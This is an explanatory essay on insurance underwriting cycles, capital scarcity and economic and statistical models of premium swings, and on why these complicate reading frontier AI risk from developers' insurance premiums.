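# Underwriting cycles, capital supply and insurance premiums as a measure of frontier AI risk

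## What a premium contains and what hard and soft markets are

An insurance premium is the price an insurer charges for promising to pay if a loss occurs. It depends on both the insurer's estimate of the risk and how much capital investors will put at risk. Insurers lose money when they underestimate the risk, so they have a stake in getting it right. This is the appeal of proposals to judge the danger of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) from what developers pay for cover. But the supply of capital rises and falls over the years, making cover more expensive in some periods and cheaper in others. Insurers call this pattern the underwriting cycle.

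If insurers charge a frontier AI developer more this year than last, has the risk grown? Something similar has already happened. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-sale prospectus discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when investors or others sue a company's managers. The prospectus also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity, the amount of risk that insurers are willing and able to take on.

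Meanwhile, global commercial insurance rates fell 5% on average in the third quarter of 2026, the ninth quarterly fall in a row, according to the broker Marsh's index (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). A premium that rises while market rates fall suggests a cause specific to the buyer. That cause could be more dangerous models. It could also be a planned share listing, because a company about to list will soon have many more people able to sue its managers and may buy more cover.

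### The parts of a premium

Actuaries build a premium from expected claims, expenses and a margin, as *Reinsurance Explained* (Bible, 2025) describes for the Australian market. Expected claims, also called the expected loss, are the average yearly payout the insurer predicts, calculated by multiplying each possible payout by its probability and adding the results. Expenses are commissions, staff and administration. The margin, called the capital load, pays investors for providing the money that covers claims in years when they far exceed the average. That money is the insurer's capital, or surplus in American usage: what the insurer owns minus what it owes, including the claims it expects to pay.

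An insurer needs more capital the further its claims in a bad year can exceed those in an average year. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 small policies, each with an independent 2% yearly chance of a $10,000 claim. It has promised up to $100m but expects to pay $2m. The standard deviation of its yearly claims is only about $140,000, so about $560,000 of capital covers a year four standard deviations worse than average. If investors want 4% a year for bearing the risk, that capital costs about $22,000 a year, or roughly 1% of expected claims.

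Now put the same $100m into a single contract, with a 2% yearly chance of a total loss and no chance of a partial one. The expected loss is again $2m. In the bad year, however, the insurer owes the whole $100m, and it has no other policies to draw on. Say that $2m comes from the part of the premium that covers the expected loss and $98m from investors. They keep their money in safe assets, collect the interest, and want 4% a year on top for the chance of losing everything. With $0.2m of expenses, the premium is

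$2m + $0.2m + (4% × $98m) ≈ $6.1m.

If investors ask for 8% instead, it is

$2m + $0.2m + (8% × $98m) ≈ $10.0m.

The chance of loss and its size are the same in both lines. The multiple, which is the premium divided by the modelled expected loss, has gone from about 3 to about 5. (Letting the rest of the premium stand in for some of the investors' money brings the two prices down a little, to about $6.0m and $9.5m.)

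If the chance of loss doubles to 4% and investors still want a 4% return, the premium rises only 31%, to about $8.0m, because most of the premium was paying for capital and the contract needs almost as much capital as before. If the required return doubles instead and the chance of loss stays at 2%, the premium rises 64%, to $10.0m. An observer who saw the $10.0m premium and assumed that investors still wanted 4% would infer a yearly chance of loss of about 6%, three times the true figure. An observer who assumed that the premium was always three times the expected loss would infer about 3.3%.

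Most reinsurers hold less than a dollar for every dollar they have promised. Bible points out that they spread their promises across countries and types of disaster, which makes their results steadier and lowers the return that investors demand. Investors in catastrophe bonds put up the full amount and lose their principal if a defined disaster happens. The worked example is closer to these investors' position than to a large, diversified company's.

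### Reinsurance layers, rate on line and the combined ratio

The $100m contract resembles a layer of reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers themselves buy. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) gives the example of $100m of cover in excess of $200m. The reinsurer covers the insurer's losses from a single catastrophe above $200m (the retention), and pays at most $100m (the limit). An insurer that wants more protection buys further layers on top, each less likely to pay out than the one below.

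Reinsurance buyers and sellers usually quote the price as rate on line, which is the premium divided by the limit. In the worked example, it rises from 6.1% to 10.0%. Froot and O'Connell consider the limit a poor stand-in for exposure because it doesn't reflect where the layer starts, so they measure price by the multiple, which is the premium per dollar of expected loss.

Bible's illustrative figures show how far rate on line and the multiple of expected loss can diverge. A low layer of an insurer's programme, A$100m in excess of A$100m, might cost A$55m: A$40m for expected loss, A$10m for volatility, and A$5m for expenses and profit. Its rate on line is 55% and its multiple is about 1.4. The highest layer may cost only 2% of its limit, nearly all of it return on capital. If the expected loss there were 0.4% of the limit, the multiple would be 5. The low layer's rate on line is more than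 25 times the high layer's, but its buyer would pay much less per dollar of expected loss.

The low layer is also much less sensitive to the price of capital. Doubling its volatility charge would raise the premium by 18%, compared with 64% in the worked example. Premiums are therefore most informative about frequent, moderate losses. The losses that worry people most about frontier AI are rare and extreme, and the expected loss is a small part of the premium for covering them.

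Another common measure in this literature is the combined ratio. *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Insurance*, defines it as claims plus expenses as a share of premiums, and one minus the ratio as the underwriting margin before investment income. An insurer with a ratio below 100% makes a profit on underwriting. Bible puts the reinsurance sector's ratio at 106.6% in 2017, the year of Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, and at 90.3% in 2023.

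The combined ratio falls when premiums rise, even if claims don't change, so a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean that risk has fallen. For rare losses, the ratio is nearly useless over short periods. For example, at a premium of $6.1m, the $100m layer has a combined ratio of about 3% in a year without a loss and over 1,600% in the year of the loss.

### How a market turns

In a soft market, premiums are stable or falling and cover is easy to find. In a hard market, premiums rise, cover may be difficult to find, and insurers' profits increase. These definitions come from *Understanding the Current Underwriting Cycle* (2021) by Holzheu and Finucane, economists at the reinsurer Swiss Re's research institute. They attribute the shifts between soft and hard markets to competition. Insurers cut prices to win market share until poor profits force some of them to withdraw capacity. Prices then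 recover, and the prospect of better profits draws in new capital, which starts the price-cutting again.

*The Arch Underwriting Clock* (2024), a one-page diagram from the insurer Arch Capital Group, arranges the stages of the cycle around a clock face. It is based on an idea that the company's former chairman Paul Ingrey developed in 1985. After a run of good years, insurers hire and open new lines of business, and underwriters ask few questions. Prices start to drop and policy wording broadens, while insurers pay brokers higher commissions to bring in customers and cheap reinsurance supports almost any business. Profits fall until investment income no longer covers underwriting losses. Insurers cut budgets and withdraw the authority they had given outside agents to write policies, and foreign companies leave the American market. In the next stage, which the diagram labels a crunch, capacity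 is scarce, wording tightens, and prices rise sharply while results are still poor. The higher premiums later restore profits and insurers' appetite for growth.

The clock is a teaching device and contains no data. *Where Is The Insurance Cycle?* (Mildenhall, 2018) rejects the regularity it implies, arguing that price and capacity swing unpredictably and never followed a predictable cycle. These swings make it harder to infer risk from premiums, whether or not they are regular.

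The reinsurance market turned hard in January 2023, when reinsurers raised the price of US property catastrophe cover to its highest level in decades. Bible reports that they had earned poor returns since 2017, with a combined ratio averaging about 100%. Then in 2022 the sector's capital fell from $675bn to $575bn. Hurricane Ian contributed, but most of the fall came from investment losses as bond yields rose and share prices dropped. Those investment losses reduced the supply of capital without changing how often hurricanes strike Florida. Besides the fall in capital, Bible lists inflation at a 40-year high and growing losses from storms and floods, both of which raise expected claims. By the end of 2024 capital had recovered to $715bn, and in July 2025 insurers in Australia and New Zealand were getting price cuts of around 10%.

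In 2023, reinsurers changed their terms as well as their prices. They narrowed the definitions of covered events, excluded more perils and raised retentions. In Australia and New Zealand, the modelled frequency with which catastrophe programmes would pay out fell from about once in three years to about once in six.

Changes of this kind raise the real cost of cover even if the premium does not change. If a reinsurer excludes a peril that made up a quarter of the expected loss on the $100m layer and still charges $6.1m, the multiple rises from about 3 to about 4, while the rate on line stays the same. The reverse happens in a soft market. Hemenway reports that buyers in the third quarter of 2026 could generally get broader terms, higher limits and lower deductibles as well as lower rates, so the 5% fall in Marsh's index probably understates how much cheaper cover had become. Rates also do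 not move together across all lines of business. In that quarter, property rates fell 10%, while rates for casualty insurance, which covers liability to other people, rose 1% because of litigation and large settlements in the United States.

### Three reasons for a price change

A premium can rise because the risk grew, because insurers came to believe that it had, or because capital became scarcer. In the $100m example the three cases look like this:

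| What changes | True yearly chance of loss | Insurers' estimate | Return investors require | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 2% | 4% | $6.1m |
| The risk grows and insurers notice | 4% | 4% | 4% | $8.0m |
| Only beliefs change | 2% | 4% | 4% | $8.0m |
| Capital becomes scarcer | 2% | 2% | 8% | $10.0m |

Froot and O'Connell use the term "probability updating" for a change in insurers' beliefs about a risk. Their example is Hurricane Andrew in 1992, after which some insurers were surprised at how badly houses in Homestead, Florida, had withstood the wind, though the houses had been just as weak the year before. Insurers who raise prices after such a discovery may overreact, but the increase still reflects what they have learned about the risk, which is what someone reading premiums wants to know. An increase caused only by scarce capital gives no new information about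 the buyer's risk.

People confuse the effect of a capital shortage on prices with the effect of new information about risk because a single event can cause both. A hurricane uses up insurers' capital, and insurers also learn from the damage how well roofs withstand wind. Froot and O'Connell argue that a price index followed over time cannot separate the two effects, and that separating them requires comparing contracts with different exposure to the event. For example, new information about Florida roofs should barely affect the price of earthquake cover in California, whereas a shortage of capital should raise the price of both that cover and hurricane cover in Florida.

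It is also possible to attribute too much of a change in premiums to capital. US liability insurance premiums soared in the mid-1980s, and *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles* cites evidence that a material part of that growth came from higher and less certain forecasts of claims rather than from cyclical influences.

Doubt about a loss estimate can raise a premium even when the estimate itself stays the same. Holzheu and Finucane distinguish capital, which is the money insurers hold, from capacity, which is the cover they will sell against it. When underwriters trust their loss estimates less, they hold more capital against each contract, so the same money supports less cover. Holzheu and Finucane use this to explain the hard market of 2018 to 2021. Marsh's index rose 22% in the last quarter of 2020 and 18% in the first quarter of 2021, although insurers and reinsurers had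 raised close to $15bn of new equity during 2020 and there was no shortage of capital as such. Insurers have little claims history for frontier AI, so one would expect their doubt about its risk to be large.

Insurers' estimates of losses may also move with the market. According to Holzheu and Finucane, underwriters tend to underestimate losses after a hard market and overestimate them after a soft one. One mechanism, according to Actuarial Review's *An Insurance Soft Market Landing*, is that actuaries set prices from past claims, which reach them late, so a few good years can keep prices down after losses have begun to rise. Even an insurer's own figure for expected loss, if an outsider could see it, would partly reflect the cycle.

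## Economic models of why prices move when risk does not

If investors could put money into insurance whenever it paid well, a shortage of capital would end almost as soon as it began. Most economic models of the underwriting cycle start from this benchmark, then change an assumption to see whether something like a hard market appears.

### The benchmark with freely available capital

In the benchmark model, the premium equals expected claims and expenses, discounted to the present and adjusted for taxes and market risk. Cummins and Danzon (1997), in *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets*, call this the arbitrage model. The model assumes that investors will supply any amount of capital as long as premiums give them the return they could get on securities of similar risk.

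Suppose a hurricane destroys a fifth of insurers' capital and the surviving insurers try to charge more. Insurance now pays better than other investments with the same risk, so new money comes in and competition pushes the premium back down to where it started. Froot and O'Connell describe this as a perfectly elastic supply curve. The price per dollar of expected loss stays fixed however large past losses were, and every buyer willing to pay that price can get cover.

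Insurance should fit the benchmark better than most industries do. A steelmaker has to build a mill before it can sell more steel, whereas an insurer's capital is mainly a financial buffer against bad years. Gron and Lucas (1998), in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, therefore see no obvious reason for a long delay between raising money and selling more cover.

In the perfect-markets model, premiums still move when interest rates change. Cummins and Danzon put the average delay before US insurers pay liability claims at around five years. At 10% interest an insurer needs $62 today to pay $100 in five years, and at 5% it needs $78. A fall in rates from 10% to 5% would therefore add 26% to the part of the premium that covers claims, with no change in risk. Interest rates are public, so anyone inferring risk from premiums can correct for this. But insurers pay most property claims within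 about two years, so discounting can't account for large swings in the price of property cover. According to *Loss Ratio Dynamics* (2022), the literature review in *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles* concluded that the perfect-markets model does not explain how premiums vary.

### The capacity-constraint model

Winter (1994), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets*, and Gron (1994), in *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets*, drop the assumption that capital moves freely. Insurers cannot diversify away all their risk, so they need surplus to pay claims in bad years. Winter assumes that they sell only as much cover as they can honour with certainty, while Gron assumes that a regulator limits their chance of insolvency. Either way, an insurer's surplus limits how much cover it can sell. Outside capital costs more than retained profits,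 so insurers are slow to replace lost surplus. After large claims they can sell less cover, and the price rises until buyers want no more than insurers can supply. The higher price raises profits, which slowly rebuild the surplus.

To put numbers on this, count cover in blocks with an expected loss of $1m each, and let the price be the premium per dollar of expected loss (the multiple). Buyers want 200 blocks minus 50 times the price. Count surplus in units of $10m, each of which supports two blocks. With 60 units of surplus, insurers can sell 120 blocks, and buyers want exactly 120 when

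200 − 50 × price = 120, so price = 1.60.

If claims destroy 12 units of surplus, the remaining 48 support only 96 blocks, and the price must rise to 2.08.

| | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus | $600m | $480m |
| Expected claims on cover sold | $120m | $96m |
| Premium per dollar of expected loss | $1.60 | $2.08 |
| Premium income | $192m | $199.7m |
| Premiums minus expected claims | $72m | $103.7m |
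| The same, as a return on surplus | 12% | 21.6% |

A 20% loss of capital has raised the price by 30%, although each block is exactly as risky as before. Insurers sell a fifth less cover but collect more premium in total. The example leaves out expenses and interest.

The size of the price rise depends on how easily buyers can do without insurance. If they were twice as responsive to price around the starting point, the same loss of capital would raise the price by 15%, and if they were half as responsive, by 60%. A law requiring AI developers to buy insurance would make their demand less responsive to price, so a given loss of capital would move premiums more.

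Regulation can also make the price swing larger. *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles* describes an extension by Winter in which the regulator caps premiums as a share of surplus. In the example, that share rises from 32% to about 42% after the loss. With a 40% cap, insurers could collect only $192m in premiums and would have to cut cover to 80 blocks, at a price of 2.40. The price then rises by 50% instead of 30%, because the rule uses premiums to measure risk, and premiums can rise with price alone.

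The price comes down as insurers rebuild surplus. If claims are average from then on, and insurers keep paying investors 12% of surplus a year and retain the rest of the profit, the price falls to 1.90 after one year, 1.77 after two, 1.69 after three and 1.65 after four. If insurers paid no dividends, it would fall to 1.67 after one year. But companies are reluctant to stop paying dividends. Gron and Lucas report that US property-casualty insurers' dividends fell much less than their earnings in 1984 and 1985.

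### Why new money stays out

This model depends on outside capital being expensive. The usual explanation is that managers know more about their company than investors do and prefer to sell shares when the price is too high, so investors treat a share sale as bad news. Gron and Lucas cite a finding that industrial companies' share prices drop 2–3% when they announce a sale. For a typical issuer, the lost market value equals about 20% of the cash raised.

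In the example, a dollar of capital added right after the loss would earn 9.6 cents more than the usual 12 cents in its first year, and a shrinking extra amount in later years. Discounted at 12%, the extra earnings are worth about 18 cents. Existing owners would lose 20 cents by raising that dollar, slightly more than this, so they do better to wait.

Insurers may face a lower cost than this, however. Gron and Lucas found that investors reacted considerably less negatively to share sales by insurers than to those by industrial companies, and about as they did to sales by banks and utilities. This makes it harder for the capacity-constraint model to explain why, as the same research found, insurers raised little new capital compared with the net worth they had lost. The sample may understate insurers' costs, because those that expected investors to react badly had good reason not to sell shares.

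The timing of share sales also depends on the stock market. In Gron and Lucas's data, insurers made 29 share issues in each of 1985 and 1986, worth $5.9bn in total, compared with four worth $223m in 1984. In 1975 and 1976, when capital also appeared to be short, they made only two. Companies in general sell far more shares when the market is rising, and Gron and Lucas think this may explain the difference. If so, one capacity shock could keep premiums high for longer than another of the same size merely because share prices were low.

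Luciano and Rochet (2021), in *Risk Appetite Fluctuations in the Insurance Industry*, include the cost of raising capital in a continuous-time model. If that cost is 20%, owners put in new money only once a dollar inside the insurer is worth $1.20 to them, and they take dividends once it is worth no more than a dollar. Between those two limits, surplus rises and falls with claims and investment results, and premiums fall as surplus rises. The swings have no fixed length. Without the cost of raising capital, the part of the premium above expected loss falls to zero in their model.

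The capacity-constraint model's implications for soft markets are less clear. In Winter's version, owners leave surplus inside the company in good years because paying it out and raising it again later is expensive. If surplus in the example reached $700m and insurers used all of it, the price would fall to 1.20 and the return on surplus to 4%. In Gron's version, prices return to their long-run level in a soft market and stay there until the next shock. Gron's version therefore implies that only hard-market premiums need correcting before they are used to measure risk, while Winter's implies that soft-market premiums do too, because they understate the risk.

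In both versions, price alone balances supply and demand, so anyone willing to pay 2.08 gets cover. *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* describes crises in which cover is unavailable or rationed even at the new prices, and combines capacity constraints with asymmetric information to account for this. Rationing also makes premiums a less reliable measure of risk, because an average of premiums paid leaves out everyone who got no offer.

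### When the insurer itself may fail

In the capacity-constraint model, buyers never worry about whether their insurer will pay. Cummins and Danzon think this is unrealistic because insolvencies among US property-liability insurers rose from about 10 a year between 1969 and 1983 to 32 a year between 1984 and 1990.

They describe an earlier model by Cagle and Harrington in which insurers choose how much capital to hold and can become insolvent. If buyers are not very sensitive to price, premiums rise after a loss, but not enough to fully restore insurers' capital. If buyers respond to both price and safety, premiums rise less. Insurers can therefore pass on only part of a loss. The simpler example above is somewhat similar, since insurers expect to earn an extra $32m over claims in the first year, against a loss of $120m.

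In Cummins and Danzon's model, the price of a policy can fall when its insurer becomes more likely to default, just as a corporate bond loses value when the company behind it may default. If a policy has expected claims of $1.00 and policyholders expect to lose five cents of that to the insurer's default, the policy is worth only 95 cents before any markup. Guaranty funds, which pay claims when US insurers fail, don't remove this risk for businesses, because they cap each payment, pay late and may exclude commercial liability.

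An insurer short of capital can raise more, but in this model some of the benefit goes to existing policyholders. Many of the losses of the mid-1980s came from policies that insurers had sold years earlier, for example to companies that later faced asbestos claims. New capital makes those old policies safer, but the owners who supply it bear the cost because the policyholders pay nothing extra.

Whether the premium on new policies then rises or falls depends largely on how customers react. Insurers can normally charge a markup because a customer who switches loses the benefit of what the insurer has learned about their risk and what they have learned about its service. A customer who thinks the insurer may fail has less to lose by leaving, so the insurer may have to cut its price to keep them. If outside capital has become very expensive, however, the insurer may have to raise its price instead,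 because premiums are the main way left to restore its financial strength. A rise is also more likely when the same shock hits every insurer, presumably because customers then have no safer insurer to switch to.

Cummins and Danzon's data on individual insurers suggest that prices fell in response to the loss shocks of the mid-1980s, even as total liability premiums rose sharply. An AI developer's premium might therefore fall because its insurer has become financially weaker. Comparing quotes from insurers of similar financial strength would reduce the chance of mistaking such a fall for lower AI risk.

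### Hidden losses and market power

Dicks and Garven (2018), in *A Theory of Capital-Driven Cycles in Insurance*, attribute the shortage of capital to investors' inability to see each insurer's losses. After an earthquake, for example, each insurer knows how much it lost on its own policies, while investors know only that there was an earthquake. Badly hit insurers present themselves as sound, and sound insurers can't prove that they are, so investors charge both the same high price for new capital. Winter (1991), in *The Liability Insurance Market*, had already attributed the insurance cycle to uncertainty and informational asymmetries.

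The effect on premiums can be large. Suppose a catastrophe occurs one year in ten and hits one insurer in five, so any given insurer has a 2% chance of being hit each year. Each of its customers has a 51% chance of a loss if it is hit and a 1% chance otherwise, or 2% overall. To be sure of paying claims, the insurer needs 51 cents of premium and capital for each dollar of cover. If it is not hit, it pays one cent in claims and has 50 cents left, so investors can expect 49 cents on average. If they require $1.10 back for each dollar they invest, they will put up 49 ÷ 1.10 = 44.5 cents. The other 6.5 cents must come from the premium, although expected claims are only 2 cents.

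Now a catastrophe hits a fifth of the insurers. Those insurers will never repay any new money, and investors can't tell which ones they are. To make up for the defaults, investors require 1.25 times as much from every insurer, or about $1.375 for each dollar. At that rate they put up only 35.6 cents, and the premium rises to 15.4 cents. The premium has gone from 3.2 to 7.7 times the expected loss, while the chance of a loss on the new policies is still 2%.

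This is the severe case in Dicks and Garven's model. If the affected insurers can still repay new loans unless a second catastrophe hits them, the required return rises by a factor of only about 1.004, and the premium barely moves. The premium increase therefore depends heavily on how much capital insurers have left when the catastrophe arrives. Insurers can also save in advance, which limits how scarce capital becomes.

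Dicks and Garven expect more severe cycles in lines of insurance where losses depend more on catastrophes. They also expect more severe cycles when catastrophes are rarer but affect more insurers at once, even if each insurer's overall chance of being affected is the same. An AI accident that caused claims at many insurers at once would fit both descriptions.

Prices can also rise because there are few sellers. Froot and O'Connell (2008), in *On The Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, argue that costly capital can give reinsurers market power, so that a small increase in the cost of financing produces a large increase in price. In the earlier example, a block of cover costs $1.6m to supply: $1m of expected claims plus a 12% return on $5m of surplus. With many sellers, that is also its price. If ten equal reinsurers each chose how much to sell, given what the others were selling, the price would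 be $1.82m. With four it would be $2.08m, the same as after the 20% loss of capital. An observer could not tell from the premium alone whether reinsurers had lost capital or were few in number.

Froot and O'Connell conclude that market power does not fully explain reinsurance prices and that costly capital plays an important part. Froot (2001), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, considered eight explanations for high catastrophe premiums and found market power and costly capital the most convincing.

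### Explanations that do not need a capital shortage

Some of the apparent cycle may come from delays. Insurers must wait for claims data and, in some US states, for regulators to approve new rates. Accounting adds another delay that makes a single price jump look gradual, because premium income in any year includes income from policies sold the year before. If an insurer sells annual policies at a steady pace and raises its price by 20% on 1 July, the average price in its accounts rises only 2.5% in that calendar year and reaches 17.5% above the old level in the next.

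Gron notes that if delays and reporting practices fully explained price movements, insurers' margins would not vary systematically with their capacity. The capacity-constraint model predicts higher margins when capacity is low, and Gron's data on four lines of insurance generally support that prediction. According to *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles*, delays are also a poor explanation for the liability crisis of the mid-1980s because the price changes were too large. Delays matter more when using current premiums to measure risk, since a premium can reflect an accurate estimate of a risk that has since changed.

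*Insurance Cycles*, a 1995 paper by Doherty and Garven, shows that a change in interest rates alters both an insurer's capital and the underwriting profit it needs. Higher rates can raise premiums by shrinking insurers' capital, as they did in 2022. They also let insurers earn more on premiums before paying claims, which lowers premiums. This second effect is weak for property catastrophe cover and strong for liability cover, so the same rise in rates can move their prices in opposite directions. The outcome for a particular insurer depends on how long its assets and liabilities last and on whether it can get reinsurance or new capital.

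Other explanations concern insurers that charge too little. *Underwriting Cycles and Business Strategies* attributes the cycle to rivalry between insurers. It is worth charging a low price now to win loyal customers who are not very sensitive to price, because they can bring large returns later. Harrington and Danzon studied this kind of price-cutting in liability insurance, and the literature offers two reasons why insurers might cut prices too much.

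One explanation is excessive optimism. Suppose ten insurers estimate an expected loss that is really $1.00. Their estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20 cents. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 69 cents on average, and if each insurer charges its own estimate, the insurer with the lowest one gets the business. Experienced insurers know about this winner's curse and add a margin for it. Still, the gap between the lowest estimate and the true expected loss grows with the spread of the estimates, which could be wide for a risk with as little claims history as frontier AI.

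The other reason is that some insurers have an incentive to gamble. The owners of a nearly insolvent insurer keep the profits if claims turn out low, and leave policyholders with much of the loss if they turn out high. Such an insurer can sell cheaply to bring in cash and report low loss forecasts to hide the underpricing from regulators. Both kinds of underpricing should show up later, when the insurers that charged too little have to raise their loss estimates by more than their competitors do, but by then anyone who used the premium to measure risk will have underestimated it.

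Finally, some swings may reflect changes in expectations. *Great (and Not So Great) Expectations* models buyers and insurers who both form expectations about losses and interest rates, so a change in those expectations moves demand and supply together. When a premium rises for this reason, an observer can infer from it what the market believes about risk. The capital load may rise at the same time, as it did in the mid-1980s. Cummins and Danzon attribute most of that period's increase in liability premiums to higher expected losses, a return to normal markups and changes in interest rates.

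### What each model predicts after a shock

A higher price combined with less cover is weak evidence of a capital shortage, because Froot and O'Connell show that probability updating can produce the same pattern. Insurers and reinsurers who come to think hurricanes are more likely may agree on higher retentions, and an economist who measures cover with the old hurricane probabilities will record a smaller quantity at a higher price. Prices in lines that the shock did not affect, such as Californian earthquake cover after a Florida hurricane, are more informative.

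| Model | Price after a loss | Quantity of cover | Untouched lines | Is the swing unrelated to the buyer's risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | No change | No change | No change | No swing occurs |
| Probability updating, with free capital | Rises on exposed contracts | Can rise or fall | No change | No, it follows beliefs about the risk |
| Capacity constraint (Winter; Gron) | Rises, then falls back over several years | Falls | Price rises if they share capital | Yes |
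| Cagle and Harrington | Rises, but too little to recover the whole loss | Falls | Price rises if they share capital | Yes |
| Cummins and Danzon | Rises or falls | Can rise or fall | Price can move either way if the same insurer sells them | Yes, though it partly reflects the insurer's own risk of default |
| Costly capital and market power (Froot and O'Connell) | Rises, possibly by a lot | Falls | Price rises if they share capital | Yes |
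| Dicks and Garven | Rises, even at insurers that escaped the loss | Falls | Price rises, most in catastrophe-driven lines | Yes |
| Reporting and regulatory lags | Recorded price changes late | No clear prediction | No change | Partly, because old news about risk arrives late |
| Interest rates (the shock is a change in rates) | Rises or falls, depending on the line | Usually moves opposite to price | Prices change in most lines, by different amounts | Yes, but observers can partly correct for it |
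| Over-optimistic or risk-seeking sellers | Too low beforehand, then rises as losses emerge | Expands beforehand, then shrinks | No direct effect | Partly, because the price follows the lowest estimates |

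## Statistical studies of whether insurance prices follow a cycle

If hard and soft markets alternated at regular intervals, anyone using premiums to measure risk could work out the market's position in the cycle and remove the cycle's effect on premiums. Economists have looked for a regular cycle since the early 1980s, mostly in the annual profits of whole insurance industries. The first studies found a cycle of about six years in the United States, but later work showed that the evidence for it was weaker than it had seemed.

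### The two-lag test

The standard test, which Boyer and Owadally (2015), in *Underwriting Apophenia and Cryptids*, trace to a 1982 paper by Brockett and Witt, regresses a measure of industry profit on its own values one and two years earlier:

profit this year = constant + a1 × (profit last year) + a2 × (profit two years ago) + random error.

The first coefficient is usually positive, because good years tend to follow good years. If the second is negative enough, profit overshoots its average on the way back from a shock, and later overshoots in the other direction. This happens when a1² + 4a2 is negative, and the time from one peak to the next is then

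period = 2π ÷ arccos(a1 ÷ (2√−a2)).

If a1 = 0.9 and a2 = −0.8, the condition holds because 0.81 − 3.2 = −2.39, which is negative. The arccosine of 0.9 ÷ 1.789 is 1.044 radians, so the period is 6.283 ÷ 1.044, or about 6.0 years.

Suppose that, with these coefficients, a shock raises the margin to 10 points above its average and no other shock follows. The margin is 9 points above average after one year, back to average after two, 7 points below after three and 5 points above after six. Each peak is about half as high as the one before, so the cycle fades without new shocks. Because those shocks arrive at random, even a real cycle will not peak at regular intervals.

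### The first estimates

Venezian (1985) ran the test on US underwriting margins by line of insurance, with fewer than 20 usable years of data for each line. For all lines combined, the coefficients were 0.92 and −0.82, which imply a period of 6.1 years. Venezian attributed the cycle to insurers setting rates by extrapolating from past claims.

Cummins and Outreville (1987) examined the ratio of premiums to claims in 13 countries from 1957 to 1979 and found a cycle in ten. The US period was again 6.1 years. Their coefficients for other countries imply periods from 4.7 years in Australia to 11.7 in Italy, though a second regression for Italy, on slightly fewer years, implies 7.4.

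One proposed explanation for the cycle is that insurers price rationally, but claims data arrive late and a calendar year's accounts mix policies from two pricing periods. Leng and Venezian (2003) tested this in *Underwriting Profits*. Under those assumptions, a year's reported result contains shocks only from that year and the two before it, so results three years apart should be uncorrelated. Data from the United States, Europe and Asia showed that they were correlated, so these delays can't be the whole explanation. Leng and Venezian also reviewed 56 published series and found that the second autoregressive coefficient was not statistically significant in 36 of them.

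### How short samples produce cycles by chance

Boyer and Owadally collected 194 series from this literature, of which 128, or 66%, had coefficients that met the condition for a cycle (a1² + 4a2 < 0). A pair of coefficients picked at random from those that let profit settle back to its average after a shock would meet this condition two-thirds of the time. Those pairs fill a triangle with corners at (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (0, 1), which has an area of 4, and the part that meets the condition has an area of 8/3.

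Random points with a positive first coefficient also gave cycles of similar length to the published ones, averaging 7.5 years (excluding any over 30 years) compared with 7.6. The same method gives a cycle of 7.2 years when applied to yearly returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1993 to 2012.

The match at two-thirds is weaker evidence against cycles than it seems, because picking coefficients at random differs from estimating them from data without a cycle. Boyer and Owadally acknowledge that the chance of drawing both a cycle and a positive first coefficient is only one-third, or one-sixth if the draw isn't confined to the triangle.

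Suppose an industry has no cycle, and 60% of any deviation in profit carries over to the next year and nothing else matters. The true coefficients on profit one and two years earlier are then 0.6 and 0. With 25 years of data, the standard error of the second coefficient is about 0.2, so an estimate of −0.2 would be unremarkable. Together with 0.6, that estimate implies a cycle of 7.5 years. Based on this standard error, roughly three samples in ten would meet the condition for a cycle. The true share is higher because this kind of regression tends to underestimate the second coefficient in short samples.

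Earlier authors had tested whether each of the two coefficients differed from zero, but not whether the pair differed from the boundary between values that imply a cycle and values that don't. Boyer and Owadally could test this for 98 series with published standard errors. Of these, 69 appeared to have a cycle, 21 passed a joint test and 11 passed a stricter one. About five series would pass a test at the 5% level by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain all of these results, although several studies reuse the same years of American data. The stricter test probably misses some real cycles because it treats the errors in the two coefficients as unrelated, when they are usually negatively correlated.

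Fourteen of the 21 came from the two 1980s studies. Regressions on later US data give longer cycles. These include the regressions in *Are Underwriting Cycles Real and Forecastable?* (Boyer, Jacquier and Van Norden, 2012) and an earlier set by Harrington and Niehaus. All the regressions below cover the whole US industry and allow for a linear trend.

| Study | Years | a1 | a2 (standard error) | Implied period |
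|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins and Outreville | 1957–1979 | 0.90 | −0.77 (0.13) | 6.1 years |
| Harrington and Niehaus | 1955–1979 | 0.94 | −0.79 (0.14) | 6.2 years |
| Harrington and Niehaus | 1960–1984 | 1.21 | −0.58 (0.23) | 9.6 years |
| Harrington and Niehaus | 1965–1989 | 1.09 | −0.59 (0.20) | 8.0 years |
| Harrington and Niehaus | 1970–1994 | 0.73 | −0.26 (0.17) | 8.1 years |
| Boyer and colleagues | 1967–2004 | 0.94 | −0.40 (0.17) | 8.6 years |

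The six-year cycle appears only in the samples that end in 1979. The cycle lengths estimated from later samples are also very imprecise. In the last row, moving the second coefficient one standard error towards zero lengthens the cycle to more than 30 years, and moving it the other way shortens it to seven. The choice of trend matters almost as much. In Boyer and Owadally's own regressions for 1969 to 2004, the cycle lasts 28 years without a trend and 9.5 with one.

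### Whether a cycle helps to forecast

Boyer and colleagues also tested whether someone in the market at the time could have used the cycle to forecast the US underwriting ratio. They used eight methods to split the ratio into a trend and a cycle, with only the data available at each date, and forecast its change one and two years ahead from 1981 onwards. None of the eight did significantly better at either horizon than simple forecasts from the ratio's past values. One year ahead, the simple forecasts had a typical error of 4.42 points, and the cycle methods had typical errors of 4.32 to 5.37 points.

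The comparison shows only that estimating a cycle does not improve on the simple forecasts, which already use past values. It does not establish their broader conclusion that past values alone cannot reliably forecast the ratio.

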